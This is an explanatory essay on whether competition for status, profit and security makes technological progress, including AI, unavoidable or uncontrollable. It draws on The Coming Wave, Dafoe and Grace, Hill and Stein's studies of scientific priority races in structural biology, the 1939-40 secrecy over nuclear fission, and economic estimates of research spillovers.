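# Does competition for status make technological progress unavoidable and uncontrollable?

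## The argument that status competition makes technology unstoppable

People, companies and states compete for prestige, income and power, and inventing something is one way to get ahead. Some writers argue that if the rewards go to whoever invents first, technology will advance whether or not it does any good, and nobody can stop or steer it. Versions of this argument appear in economics, international relations and, in recent years, disputes over whether anyone could slow down artificial intelligence.

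The suspicion that humans have lost control of technology is older than the AI industry. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, recounts its history in the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*. From the 1960s to the 1980s, scholars such as Jacques Ellul, Lewis Mumford and Langdon Winner described technology almost as an agent in its own right, with humans having little control over it. Later historians and sociologists objected that when they looked closely at any actual invention, they found only people, with their interests and disagreements. "Technological determinism" became a critics' term for a position that few scholars admit to holding. The argument from competition is compatible with that objection because, in it, only people drive technology forward, and they do so because of what they stand to win or lose.

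### The incentives in *The Coming Wave*

Mustafa Suleyman and the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar make a widely read version of this argument in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book about AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, so he takes part in the competition he describes. The opening chapter names three incentives: competition between states, enormous financial rewards, and an open research culture spread across many countries. They write that these incentives will lead a great many governments and private groups to continue whatever regulators do. They consider moratoriums unlikely because they find it hard to see what would persuade a state or a corporation to give up such valuable technology unilaterally.

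The book's eighth chapter, "Unstoppable Incentives", has a longer list, which survival8's blog summary, *Why We Won't Say No (Ch8)* (2026), presents as five motives. The first is national rivalry. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. The match struck China much as the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik had struck the United States, and Beijing responded with a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. An arms race can start even if nobody wants one, as long as each government assumes that the others are already racing. The second motive is the open culture of science, in which researchers earn prestige by publishing and their results reach everyone.

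The third motive is money. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s ended in a crash, but the country kept the rails, and the sums on offer today are far larger. Wally Boston's *The Coming Wave*, another summary, repeats a forecast by the accountancy firm PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. The fourth motive is need, because dealing with climate change and ageing populations requires new tools. The last is ego. Scientists want to be first, entrepreneurs want empires, and engineers want to solve problems simply because they can.

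Status plays a fairly small part here. Ego comes last in the long list and is missing from the short list in the opening chapter. Status also has indirect effects, since prestige is much of researchers' reward in open science, and a "Sputnik moment" presumably wounds a government's pride as well as frightening it. But much of the pressure comes from profit and fear of rivals, which would still push technology forward if inventors cared nothing for status. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a comparable list for advanced AI: profit, national security and the psychology of developers. On psychology, it singles out the human habit of wearing blinders to see oneself as doing good, which is closer to self-deception than to vanity.

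### The argument in five steps

Status is a person's or group's rank in the esteem of others, so gaining it means rising relative to someone else. If every member of a village chess club improves by the same amount, the games get better but the members' ranking stays the same. A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. For example, a smart suit helps at a job interview only if it is smarter than what the other candidates wear. If every candidate spends twice as much on a suit, nobody's chances change and everyone is poorer. Credit for a discovery is also positional, because only one person or group can be first.

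An externality is a harm or benefit that an action brings to people who had no part in deciding on it. For example, a household that uses a wood stove exposes its neighbours to smoke, and a commuter who gets a flu vaccination protects strangers on the bus. Competition for status through invention produces externalities regardless of what the invention does, because whoever climbs in a ranking pushes somebody else down.

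With these terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. People compete for status, income and prestige, and inventing is a way to win them.
2. These rewards do not track what an invention is worth to society.
3. Abstaining changes nothing, because a rival will take the place of anyone who abstains.
4. Groups that hold back lose to groups that do not.
5. Agreements to hold back do not last.

The first claim explains why people build technology, and the second explains why that should worry us. The remaining claims are meant to rule out three ways of stopping it: one person could refuse to build, a whole company or country could refuse, or all of them could agree to refuse together. The argument holds only if all three would fail.

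People win status by inventing things, and this is the easiest part of the argument to illustrate. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) describes how Charles Darwin hurried *On the Origin of Species* into print after learning that a colleague had arrived at nearly the same theory. People get no such credit for holding back. The journalist Andrew Marantz, quoted on the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped, said that prudently leaving something unbuilt is "no way to get into the history books".

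An inventor can gain more or less from an invention than everyone else does, so the gap between reward and social value does not imply that most inventions do harm. Suleyman and Bhaskar credit inventors and entrepreneurs with raising living standards for billions of people. At the other extreme, Ethics Unwrapped describes a senior employee of an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50 percent. When asked how one could keep building it, the employee said that in the meantime the job paid for a nice house and car. The employee collected the salary while everyone shared the risk, which is an extremely large externality.

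Elon Musk has expressed the reasoning behind the third step, saying that as long as somebody is going to build AI with general abilities, he might as well try to be the first. Anyone who reasons this way becomes another rival, which gives the next person the same excuse to continue. The belief that abstaining is pointless can therefore help make itself true, and in principle abstaining could stop being pointless if enough people changed their minds. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, reports a stronger version from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which abstaining does harm because reckless developers get there first if careful ones slow down.

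In the fourth step, groups rather than individuals compete, and they compete for security and power rather than esteem. Politicians and executives often talk about AI in these terms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Donald Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and the view of Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, that it is important to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such statements are good evidence that leaders believe the claim, but they do little to show that it is true, especially when the speaker sells the product. The claim also applies to fewer inventions than the one about status. An invention may bring its maker a prize or a fortune without giving the maker's country any advantage, and a country that goes without it then loses nothing to its rivals.

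*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an AI race as something that may serve each participant's short-term interest while leaving humanity worse off. Pessimists argue that everyone might gain from an agreement to stop, but each party would gain more by secretly breaking it, and no world authority exists to punish violators. Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* calls the logic of nation-states "utterly inevitable". A review of the book from NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, argues that competition follows only once leaders adopt the standpoint of rival states, and that leaders are free to choose détente.

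Grace makes a different objection, that cooperation rarely requires a treaty binding every party on earth. She observes that hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, although they are arguably handsomer than modern ones. This took no formal agreement, because people do not want to look odd. Concern for the esteem of others, which drives inventors to invent in the argument's first step, can evidently also keep people from doing things.

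### Unavoidable and uncontrollable

People persuaded by the argument tend to draw two conclusions at once, though neither follows from the other. The first is that a technology is unavoidable, meaning that it arrives whatever anyone chooses. The second is that it is uncontrollable, meaning that nobody can choose its timing, its order relative to other technologies, its design, its owners or its uses.

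A technology can be unavoidable even though people make real choices about it. Dafoe explains in his interview that history is more than the sum of everybody's efforts, because a social system can offset an effort partly, fully or more than fully. Suppose that a laboratory closes and its staff and customers all move to a competitor. Closing was a real choice, but the total amount of research stays the same.

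The electric car illustrates how people might control when a technology arrives even if its arrival is unavoidable. Some electric cars already existed in the 1920s. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested as a moderate view that technical constraints ruled out a full switch to them that early, but that costly investments, made with some foresight, might have brought the modern electric car forward by five or ten years. If he is right, and if some company would have sold such a car once batteries were good and cheap enough, whatever its competitors did, then the electric car was unavoidable but its timing was still open to choice. That choice mattered, because ten more years of cleaner air in large cities would have been worth having.

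Dafoe is wary of relying too much on such cases. He thinks that people often overstate how much early choices matter, and that societies frequently took the path whose benefits most outweighed its drawbacks anyway. In AI, he argues, the central ideas had to wait until computing power was cheap, and once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, somebody would have found them. Choices can therefore change the date of discovery within a window of years, but are unlikely to move it outside that window.

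People can also lose control of a technology that nothing forced them to create. In an example from the book, quoted in Goodreads' *The Coming Wave Quotes*, Thomas Edison invented the phonograph so that people could record their thoughts for posterity and to help the blind, and was horrified that most buyers just wanted to play music. He could have chosen not to build it, but once he had, he could not decide how people would use it. An inventor's loss of control is less serious than society's, because a legislature or a court can restrict a use that the inventor has no power to prevent.

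Much writing on the subject does not distinguish between unavoidable and uncontrollable progress. Suleyman and Bhaskar define "containment" as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies", so their doubt that containment is possible covers both stopping a technology and steering it. People who warn that reckless developers will get there first assume that the outcome depends on who builds the technology, and they urge careful developers to build it first. They therefore accept that ownership is still open to choice, and probably design as well. Their warning may be a sound reason to join a race, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that nobody can influence where the race leads.

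### Who holds which version

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate whole jobs, make the strongest version of this argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, which ends by inviting readers to apply for a job at the company, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people now decide. They think the only real choice is whether to hasten the automation of work or wait for others to start it. They accept that societies can delay or regulate a technology that offers overwhelming advantages, but argue that societies cannot forgo it.

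Suleyman sounds nearly as fatalistic in places, but his book as a whole is less so. He ends the opening chapter by saying that containment does not look possible and yet must be. Later, in a passage quoted in an Issues in Science and Technology review, he writes that the wave of new technology "can be slowed", at least for a time and in some areas, and he recommends slowing it to buy time for safety work. In another line, quoted by readers on Goodreads, he says the task is not to "vainly stop the wave but to sculpt it". He treats the arrival of these technologies as nearly unavoidable but thinks people should try to influence the form they take.

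Dafoe takes a similar middle position with more theory behind it. He argues that technology creates new possibilities and that military and economic competition pushes societies to pursue them, but that people keep some say over how a technology develops, who develops it and what it is first used for. Because he thinks the system pushes back against attempts to change it, he advises reformers to focus their efforts where the effects will last rather than where an equal counterpressure will cancel them.

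Grace rejects the premise that the pressure is overwhelming. She writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies", and like Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, she has compiled a list of valuable technologies that people refused or slowed. She suspects that much of the fatalism comes from a bad habit of treating any nonzero force as unlimited. People then count a temporary delay as no delay, and a regulation that misses some dangerous projects as worthless.

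Her evidence that the incentives are weaker than people assume includes penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious, well-resourced attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Success would have brought fame and a fortune, and no one was trying to hold the drug back. Penicillin did arrive in the end, so the case does little to weaken the claim that useful technologies are unavoidable. But it suggests that the incentives can be weak enough to let a useful technology arrive a decade later than it could have.

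## Do people invent for status?

Few people doubt that some inventors want to be famous, but the argument from competition works only if the wish for status makes people invent things they otherwise wouldn't, or invent them sooner. Academic science is a good place to test this, because scientists earn little from selling their discoveries and keep careful records of who made them first.

### Science as a contest for priority

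The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why scientists care so much about priority, the credit that goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Once a physicist publishes a law of nature, anyone may use it without paying, so the physicist cannot make a living by selling it. Merton wrote in 1957 that the only property right left to scientists is "the recognition by others" of their part in the result. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses this passage as its motto.

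Merton (1968), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, argued that scientists have long raced to publish results before their rivals, and called it a myth that only modern scientists do so. He was answering readers of James Watson's memoir about the discovery of DNA's structure, who thought Watson's open rivalry marked a new kind of scientist. More than two centuries earlier, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz had fought over who invented calculus first.

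Such quarrels show that scientists want credit for work they have done, but not that they did the work for the credit. The Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman was at the centre of a recent priority dispute over the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional spaces. But he turned down both the Fields Medal and a million-dollar prize.

### Positional competition

Economists have a more general account of contests that only a few people can win. Fred Hirsch's *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of a 1976 book, argued that no amount of economic growth can satisfy everybody's desire for distinction or a leadership position. *Progress on Tiptoe*, a 1977 review of the book in the Harvard Crimson, compared such contests to a circus crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

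Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, uses two thought experiments to show that people care about comparisons more in some matters than in others. In the first, readers choose between a house of 4,000 square feet where everyone else has 6,000, and a house of 3,000 square feet where everyone else has 2,000. Most pick the smaller house. In the second, they choose between four weeks of holiday while others get six, and two weeks while others get one. Most pick the four weeks. Frank concludes that people spend too much on houses and take too little leisure, much as rival countries can keep buying weapons without becoming safer.

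Kashdan and Klein object that this conclusion assumes leisure is much less positional than the things people buy, and they doubt that it is. The assumption seems more plausible in research, where colleagues notice who published first but rarely how much holiday anyone took.

Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, points out that Hirsch, who coined the term, meant goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, such as access to the seashore, whether or not people value them by comparison with what others have. On this definition, people can end up in a wasteful contest for positional goods even if they care nothing for status. Suppose thirty young biologists love studying cells, but there are only three permanent posts. To get one, they have to publish more than each other, and if everyone trains for two more years, there will still be three posts. An outsider could easily think they were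 competing for esteem.

Competing for status can take more effort without changing anyone's rank. In a hypothetical example, three laboratories are trying to work out the structure of the same protein, which would take each of them 600 hours. Laboratory A works 30 hours a week, B works 25 and C works 20, so they finish after 20, 24 and 30 weeks. If B alone doubled its hours, it would finish in 12 weeks and beat A. C could also beat A by doubling its hours, so all three have a reason to speed up. But if they all double their hours, they finish after 10, 12 and 15 weeks, in the same order as before. None of them gains status, even though their staff have given up evenings and other projects.

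But the laboratories have achieved more than the crowd on tiptoe, because anyone who needs the protein's structure gets it ten weeks earlier. Whether the race was worthwhile depends on how much those ten weeks matter to other people.

### What it costs to come second

How hard people race should depend on how much more credit the first team gets than the second. If both teams got equal credit, neither would need to hurry. Hill and Stein measured this difference in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Two teams that study the same protein are looking for the same answer, so their papers are easy to compare.

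Journals require these researchers to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The entry then usually stays hidden for two to six months. Hill and Stein searched for cases in which two or more teams had uploaded the same structure before any of them could see a rival's. The teams had therefore worked independently, and the one whose structure became public first counted as the winner. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

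Losing projects did worse, but by much less than the phrase "winner takes all" suggests. They were 2.6 percent less likely to result in a published paper and nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. Their papers received 21 percent fewer citations, so of every 100 citations to the two papers, the winner got 56 and the loser 44. Most of this difference arose because editors of leading journals prefer novelty. Among papers in the same journal, the losers' citations were only 4 percent lower.

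Papers that came out within a month of each other received similar numbers of citations, while a paper that came out eight months after its rival lost about half its citations. Teams partly choose how long to delay, so the delay itself may not account for the whole loss. But if the figures are roughly right, laboratory B in the example, two weeks behind A, would lose almost no citations.

Scientists who lost a race received 20 percent fewer citations for their later work, and those at the start of their careers received 34 percent fewer. Reputation also affected who got the credit. When a well-known laboratory beat a little-known one, it received 65 percent of the citations, but when the little-known laboratory won, it received only 46 percent. Merton had suspected something similar decades earlier, partly because Nobel laureates admitted they had benefited from it. An unknown scientist who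 makes a discovery first may therefore gain less status than the argument from competition assumes.

Teams that learned of their defeat before finishing could still change course, and many did. They took about 1.4 years longer than teams that had already uploaded their work, added more structures to their papers, and wrote more about what the protein does. This group excludes anyone who gave up, but the comparison shows that losing a race can lead researchers to unanswered questions.

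Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. The table compares their average guesses with the archive's records, both for all races and for the races most like the one in the question.

| | All races | Most comparable races | Scientists' guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance of still publishing after that | 85% | 98% | 67% |
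| Citations lost relative to the winner | 21% | 13.5% | 59% |

Multiplying the risk by the loss gives a rough estimate of how much the threat should worry a scientist. By their own guesses, scientists should expect to lose about 16 percent of their citations, but by the measured figures, about 1 percent or less. If fear of losing makes them hurry, many are hurrying far more than the penalty justifies. In that case, some of the pressure to race comes from a mistake, and better information could relieve it, as Hill and Stein hope. Less pressure could also improve the work, since a companion study by the same two economists found that racing lowers its quality.

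This conclusion calls for caution. The risk is low as measured in a field where everybody already hurries, so a team that slowed down alone might lose more often. Biologists may also have been thinking of broader kinds of overlap than two teams solving the same structure. Citations are an imperfect measure of esteem, because a scientist may mind coming second for its own sake. The penalty may also be smaller in economics, where two papers are rarely such close substitutes, and larger in pure mathematics, where repeating a result has less value than repeating an experiment.

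### Money, curiosity and independence

People who race for priority may still have chosen research for other reasons. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual young biologists had received from different employers. Employers who let researchers pursue and publish their own work tended to offer lower salaries. Stern compared offers to the same person because the best candidates attract both money and freedom, which would hide the pattern in a comparison between people. Biologists who took the freer jobs typically gave up some salary, but salary data cannot show whether they did so for the chance to win recognition or for the pleasure of choosing their own questions.

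In *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010), Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen compared what scientists and engineers in American companies wanted from a job with how much they patented. People who cared a lot about intellectual challenge, independence and salary tended to patent more, while those who cared about job security tended to patent less. The survey did not ask about the esteem of colleagues, so it cannot rule out status as a motive. Even if it had asked, people might have understated their desire for status, since they may be more willing to admit to curiosity than to vanity.

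Inventors' responses to taxes are evidence of their motives that doesn't depend on what they say. Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues studied American inventors from 1920 onwards in *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (2022). When a state taxed personal or corporate income more heavily, inventors there produced fewer patents, and some moved to other states. A tax that takes the same share of everyone's income doesn't change who earns more than whom, so inventors who cared only about their rank would have had little reason to respond. They, or the companies paying for their research, also seem to care how much money they keep.

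Status is therefore one motive among several, and probably not the largest in industry, so less vain people would still invent.

### Can status-seeking slow growth?

Even if the desire for status makes individuals work harder, a society full of status-seekers need not innovate faster. Chu, Fan and Wang (2020), in *Status-Seeking Culture and Development of Capitalism*, built a model of economic growth in which people enjoy being richer than others. In a general version of the model, a household's well-being at any moment is

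ln *c* + κ · *v*(*a*/*ā*)

Here *c* is what the household consumes, *a* is its wealth and *ā* is the average wealth of all households. The function *v* rises as the household gets richer relative to the average, and κ measures how much the household cares about its relative wealth.

If κ is higher, households save more to get ahead, which lowers the interest rate. Future profits are then worth more today, so entrepreneurs start firms with new products while the market is still fairly small, and the economy leaves stagnation earlier. But firms keep entering, and each one ends up with a smaller market. Improving a product is worth less to a firm that sells fewer units, so firms invest less in improvements and long-run growth falls. The households are all alike, so they all save more and none becomes richer than the others, just as the three laboratories doubled their hours and finished in the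 same order.

With numbers chosen to fit the United States, raising κ from 0 to 0.5 makes industrial takeoff happen about four years earlier but cuts long-run growth from 2 percent a year to 1.2 percent. Average incomes then take about 58 years to double instead of about 35.

Chu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 81 countries. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people who named thrift as an important quality was associated with growth about 0.8 points a year faster in the poorest country and about 0.65 points slower in the richest. This is weak evidence about status. People may be thrifty because they are cautious, and saving can help a poor country grow whatever the reason for it. The estimates could also reflect other lasting differences between countries. Households in the model seek status by owning wealth, while the argument from competition is about people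 who seek it by inventing. The model is mainly useful for showing that more competition for status need not bring more technology in the long run.

### The fission secret of 1939–40

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, asked his colleagues to give up the reward that Merton describes. He had learned in January that uranium atoms could split. If each splitting atom released more than one neutron, the neutrons might split further atoms in a chain reaction, which somebody might use to make a bomb. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled writing on 2 February to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group of physicists in Paris. He proposed that British, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if they found such neutrons.

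In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and told Szilard that the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard wrote to Joliot, Fermi did too. He mentioned his own work on fission but said nothing about keeping it secret. In March, Joliot's group announced in the journal *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

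Meanwhile German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard had persuaded a reluctant Fermi to delay the Columbia group's papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a new plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Leading physicists in Britain and a group in Washington promised to help. Joliot's group refused, and in April it published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

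Priority was only part of the reason the French refused, since Weisskopf's plan would have protected it. They feared that people who published would eclipse them, and that they might struggle to raise money for nuclear power if they were not first. The second is the kind of worry Hirsch's account predicts, because they needed to win to continue their work. But Joliot also believed in open science, and the group thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees of little standing. They also expected any secret to reach Germany anyway, and a mistaken American news report had convinced them that it was already out.

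The two groups also cooperated. A recollection from the French side, which the Atomic Heritage Foundation has preserved, describes their exchange with Fermi as "a kind of collaboration by publication", in which each group used the other's results.

After war broke out in September, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard saw that not publishing would hurt young physicists more than famous ones, and suggested a fund to top up their salaries, but the government committee he approached did almost nothing. In 1940 he held back a paper of his own, and a senior colleague at Columbia got Fermi to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi's silence may have mattered a great deal, because German scientists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it for their reactors, and turned to a rare form of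 hydrogen that they never got enough of.

In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to journal editors with a plan much like Weisskopf's. The editors would send him papers on fission before printing them, and his committee would circulate the sensitive ones to a few researchers. He expected to publish these eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without any government involvement.

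Breit had several advantages that Szilard had lacked. He spoke for a respected institution, while Szilard had no job. He also worked through editors, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through one journal, the *Physical Review*. Above all, German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The promise of dated credit made it easier for physicists to stay silent, but it was probably not decisive. The French had turned down similar protection in peacetime, then stopped publishing once their country was at war.

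The American physicists gave up publication but carried on with the research. Fermi and Szilard kept working towards a chain reaction even though they could expect no public credit for years, because they had other reasons, including fear of a German bomb.

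## When the reward for inventing differs from its value to society

Most economists who study innovation would agree with the argument's second step, that the reward for an invention doesn't match its value to society. But if inventors usually earn less than their inventions are worth to society, competition produces too little technology rather than too much.

Suppose a baker finds a way to keep bread fresh for an extra day. If bakeries in other towns copy the method, their customers benefit, but the first baker earns nothing from the copying. Economists call a benefit that goes to people other than the inventor a spillover. A baker who considers only his own profits ignores this benefit, so he may skip experiments that would have been well worth their cost to society as a whole.

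Now suppose the bakery spends £1,000 on a more eye-catching wrapper and attracts customers from the shop across the road. It gains £5,000 in profit and its rival loses the same amount. This is business stealing, profit that an innovator takes from rivals without creating new value. Everyone eats the same bread as before, and society is £1,000 poorer. Duplicated research wastes money in a similar way, because society rarely needs two solutions to the same problem.

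### A race for a prize of 100

Around 1980, Glenn Loury and other economists began to model races for patents, in which the winner takes most or all of the reward. Such a race can waste the entire value of the invention, as a simple example shows. Suppose a patent is worth 100 to the winner, the invention is also worth 100 to society, and entering the race costs 10. Every entrant is sure to solve the problem and has an equal chance of being first.

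With five firms in the race, each expects to win 20 on average and keep 10 after costs, so more firms enter. Entry stops at ten firms, when each spends 10 and expects to win 10. Together they spend 100 to win a prize of 100. A single firm would have produced the same invention for 10 and left society 90 better off.

Each firm ignores what its entry costs the others. With nine firms, each expects to win about 11.1. When a tenth joins, this falls to 10, so the newcomer's expected winnings come entirely from its rivals. The extra firms might still be worth having if they made the invention arrive sooner, but the time saved would have to be worth 90 to somebody.

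Extra firms are more useful when any one of them may fail. Suppose each firm has only a 20 percent chance of solving the problem, whatever happens to the others, and that if several succeed, each is equally likely to be first. One firm gives society a 20 percent chance of getting the invention. A second adds 16 percentage points, because it matters only if the first fails. A fourth adds just over 10, which barely repays its cost, and a fifth does not repay its cost. But firms enter as long as they expect to make money, so eight will enter.

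If spillovers make the invention worth 500 to society while the patent still pays 100, each extra chance of success is worth five times as much to society. It would then be worth having eleven firms enter, but still only eight do.

| | Firms worth having | Firms that enter |
|---|---|---|
| Success certain, invention worth 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 20% chance each, invention worth 100 | 4 | 8 |
| 20% chance each, invention worth 500 | 11 | 8 |

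The uncertainty can also disappear partway through a race. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, describe this in structural biology, where a team must grow a crystal of a protein before it can work out the protein's shape. Growing crystals is largely trial and error, so a second team makes success more likely. Once one team has a crystal, the rest is mostly steady work, and a second team adds little. In the field's early days, scientists usually left a protein alone if someone else had announced a crystal of it. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and structural biologists now tend to keep their projects secret.

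### Hurried science

A race can also make the winning result worse. Hill and Stein, who had already measured what scientists lose by coming second, modelled two scientists who work in secret on the same problem. Each has to decide how long to work before publishing. The value of the project to a scientist who spends time *m* on it is

*e*^(−*rm*) · *P* · *Q*(*m*) · [π*w* + (1 − π)*l*]

Here *P* is the project's potential, or how much other scientists want the answer, and *Q*(*m*) is the quality of the work, which improves ever more slowly with time. The chance of finishing first is π, the winner gets a share *w* of the credit, and the loser gets a smaller share *l*. The first term discounts later rewards at a rate *r*. Working longer improves the result but delays the reward and lowers the chance of winning.

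Suppose six months of work would achieve 70 percent of a project's possible quality and a year would achieve 90 percent. A scientist with no rival and a little patience would take the year. Now suppose there is a rival, the loser gets half as much credit as the winner, and the scientist has a 90 percent chance of winning after six months but only a 30 percent chance after a year. Ignoring the delay, hurrying is worth 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67, and taking the year is worth 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59. The rival makes the same calculation, so both hurry.

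A project's potential raises the payoff from fast and slow work by the same proportion, so it doesn't by itself change how fast scientists work. But scientists invest more in starting projects with high potential, so they are more likely to have a rival on those projects. Hill and Stein therefore predicted that scientists would do their most hurried and careless work on the most important problems.

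Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 proteins whose structures scientists had added to the Protein Data Bank for the first time. The archive scores every structure on how much detail the experiment captured, how well the proposed model fits data the scientists had set aside, and how many of its angles are physically implausible. Its staff calculate or check these scores, so scientists cannot inflate them. Hill and Stein estimated a protein's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, using facts available beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it.

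Hill and Stein found that proteins near the top of this scale (the 90th percentile) were about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than those near the bottom (the 10th). Scientists finished work on them more than two months sooner, and its quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large difference. The pattern also appeared among different projects by the same senior scientist, so careless people choosing fashionable proteins does not fully explain it.

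Hill and Stein checked whether important proteins are simply harder to work out. Adjusting for the proteins' size, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the difference by only a tenth. They also compared other scientists with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many different proteins as possible. These teams have less reason to worry about being first, because they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, while other scientists publish on more than four-fifths. Both groups of scientists did work of similar quality on proteins that few people cared about, but the other scientists' work fell further behind as the proteins became more important. Hill and Stein attribute a drop in quality of 0.4 standard deviations to competition, and they think this estimate is probably too low, because the structural-genomics teams may have felt some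 pressure too.

They then ran a questionnaire experiment. Structural biologists asked to imagine a project with almost certainly no rival said they would finish it in 17 months, while those asked to imagine a likely rival said 11 months. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments. More than 8,000 researchers took part across ten fields, from ecology to social psychology, and in every field the threat of a rival made them plan to finish sooner. The researchers were reporting what they expected to do, which may differ from what they would do, but their answers agree with the evidence from the archive.

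Later scientists recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by working out the same proteins again, but on average the best version appeared four years after the first. The delay could matter to patients, because designing a drug to fit a protein requires a detailed structure. Improving a structure also usually means growing a new crystal and starting almost from scratch. Hill and Stein counted between 19,000 and 55,000 repeated structures, depending on how strictly they defined a repeat. They multiplied these by a cost of $80,000 to $160,000 each, which gives a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The Human Genome Project, by comparison, cost about $3 billion.

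The high figure is based on the assumption that racing caused every repeat, including those that did not improve on the original. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from having a rough structure sooner. A rough structure might be enough for someone who only wants to know roughly what a protein does. Hill and Stein do not conclude that science should be less competitive overall, because competition may also make people work harder. But they provide good evidence that scientists pursuing credit sacrifice quality that others would have valued.

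### What research returns

People can waste effort on invention by racing or duplicating each other's work, but spillovers could still be large enough to make more research worthwhile. To compare these effects, economists have to separate the firms that benefit from a competitor's research from those that lose customers because of it.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated what other firms gain by learning from a firm's research from what they lose when it takes their customers. The study measured how similar American firms were in the technologies they patented and, separately, in the products they sold. If a chip maker does more research, a company that uses similar technology in hearing aids can learn from the results without losing any customers, while a company that sells rival chips built in a different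 way loses customers and learns little. The study found that the gains to other firms were larger than the losses, and that the return on research to society was at least twice the return to the firm that did it.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2015. They estimated that an extra $100 of research raises the economy's output by about $58 a year but raises the output of the firm that pays for it by only about $14. Their formulas also show where these gains come from:

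| | Gain to the firm | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| The firm becomes more productive | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| The firm takes output from rivals | $10.10 | – |
| Other firms use its ideas | – | $54.20 |
| Total | $13.60 | $57.70 |

By these estimates, most of a firm's reward for research comes from taking business from rivals, while most of the benefit to society comes from spillovers. This strongly supports the claim that rewards do not track value. It also means that firms do too little research, because they earn about a quarter of what it is worth to society. The breakdown is rough, since Lucking and colleagues treat all firms as alike and assume that half of what rivals lose comes from lower output rather than lower prices.

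Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid tracing individual spillovers by looking at the whole economy. Suppose that the United States did no research for a year and then carried on exactly where it had left off. Every later advance would arrive a year late, leaving people about 1.8 percent poorer in each later year than they would have been. The country would save one year's research spending, which is about 2.7 percent of its income. If *g* is the growth rate, *r* is the rate at which people discount future income, and *x*/*y* is the share of income spent on research, the ratio of benefit to cost is

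(*g*/*r*) ÷ (*x*/*y*) = (0.018/0.05) ÷ 0.027 ≈ 13.3

$1 of research returns about $13 on average. The cost already includes failed and duplicated projects, and business stealing cancels out because one firm's gain is another's loss.

This figure is probably too high in some respects. It falls to about $8 if the benefits take ten years to arrive, and to $4 if the cost includes the new machinery needed to use new ideas. It would also be lower if people would have made some of the advances through their ordinary work. But it leaves out most improvements in health and all benefits to other countries. It is also an average, so doubling research spending would not necessarily double the benefits.

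In 2004, the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2 percent of the value of new technology between 1948 and 2001. He counted only profits beyond a normal return on investment as their share. Consumers got most of the rest through lower prices and better products.

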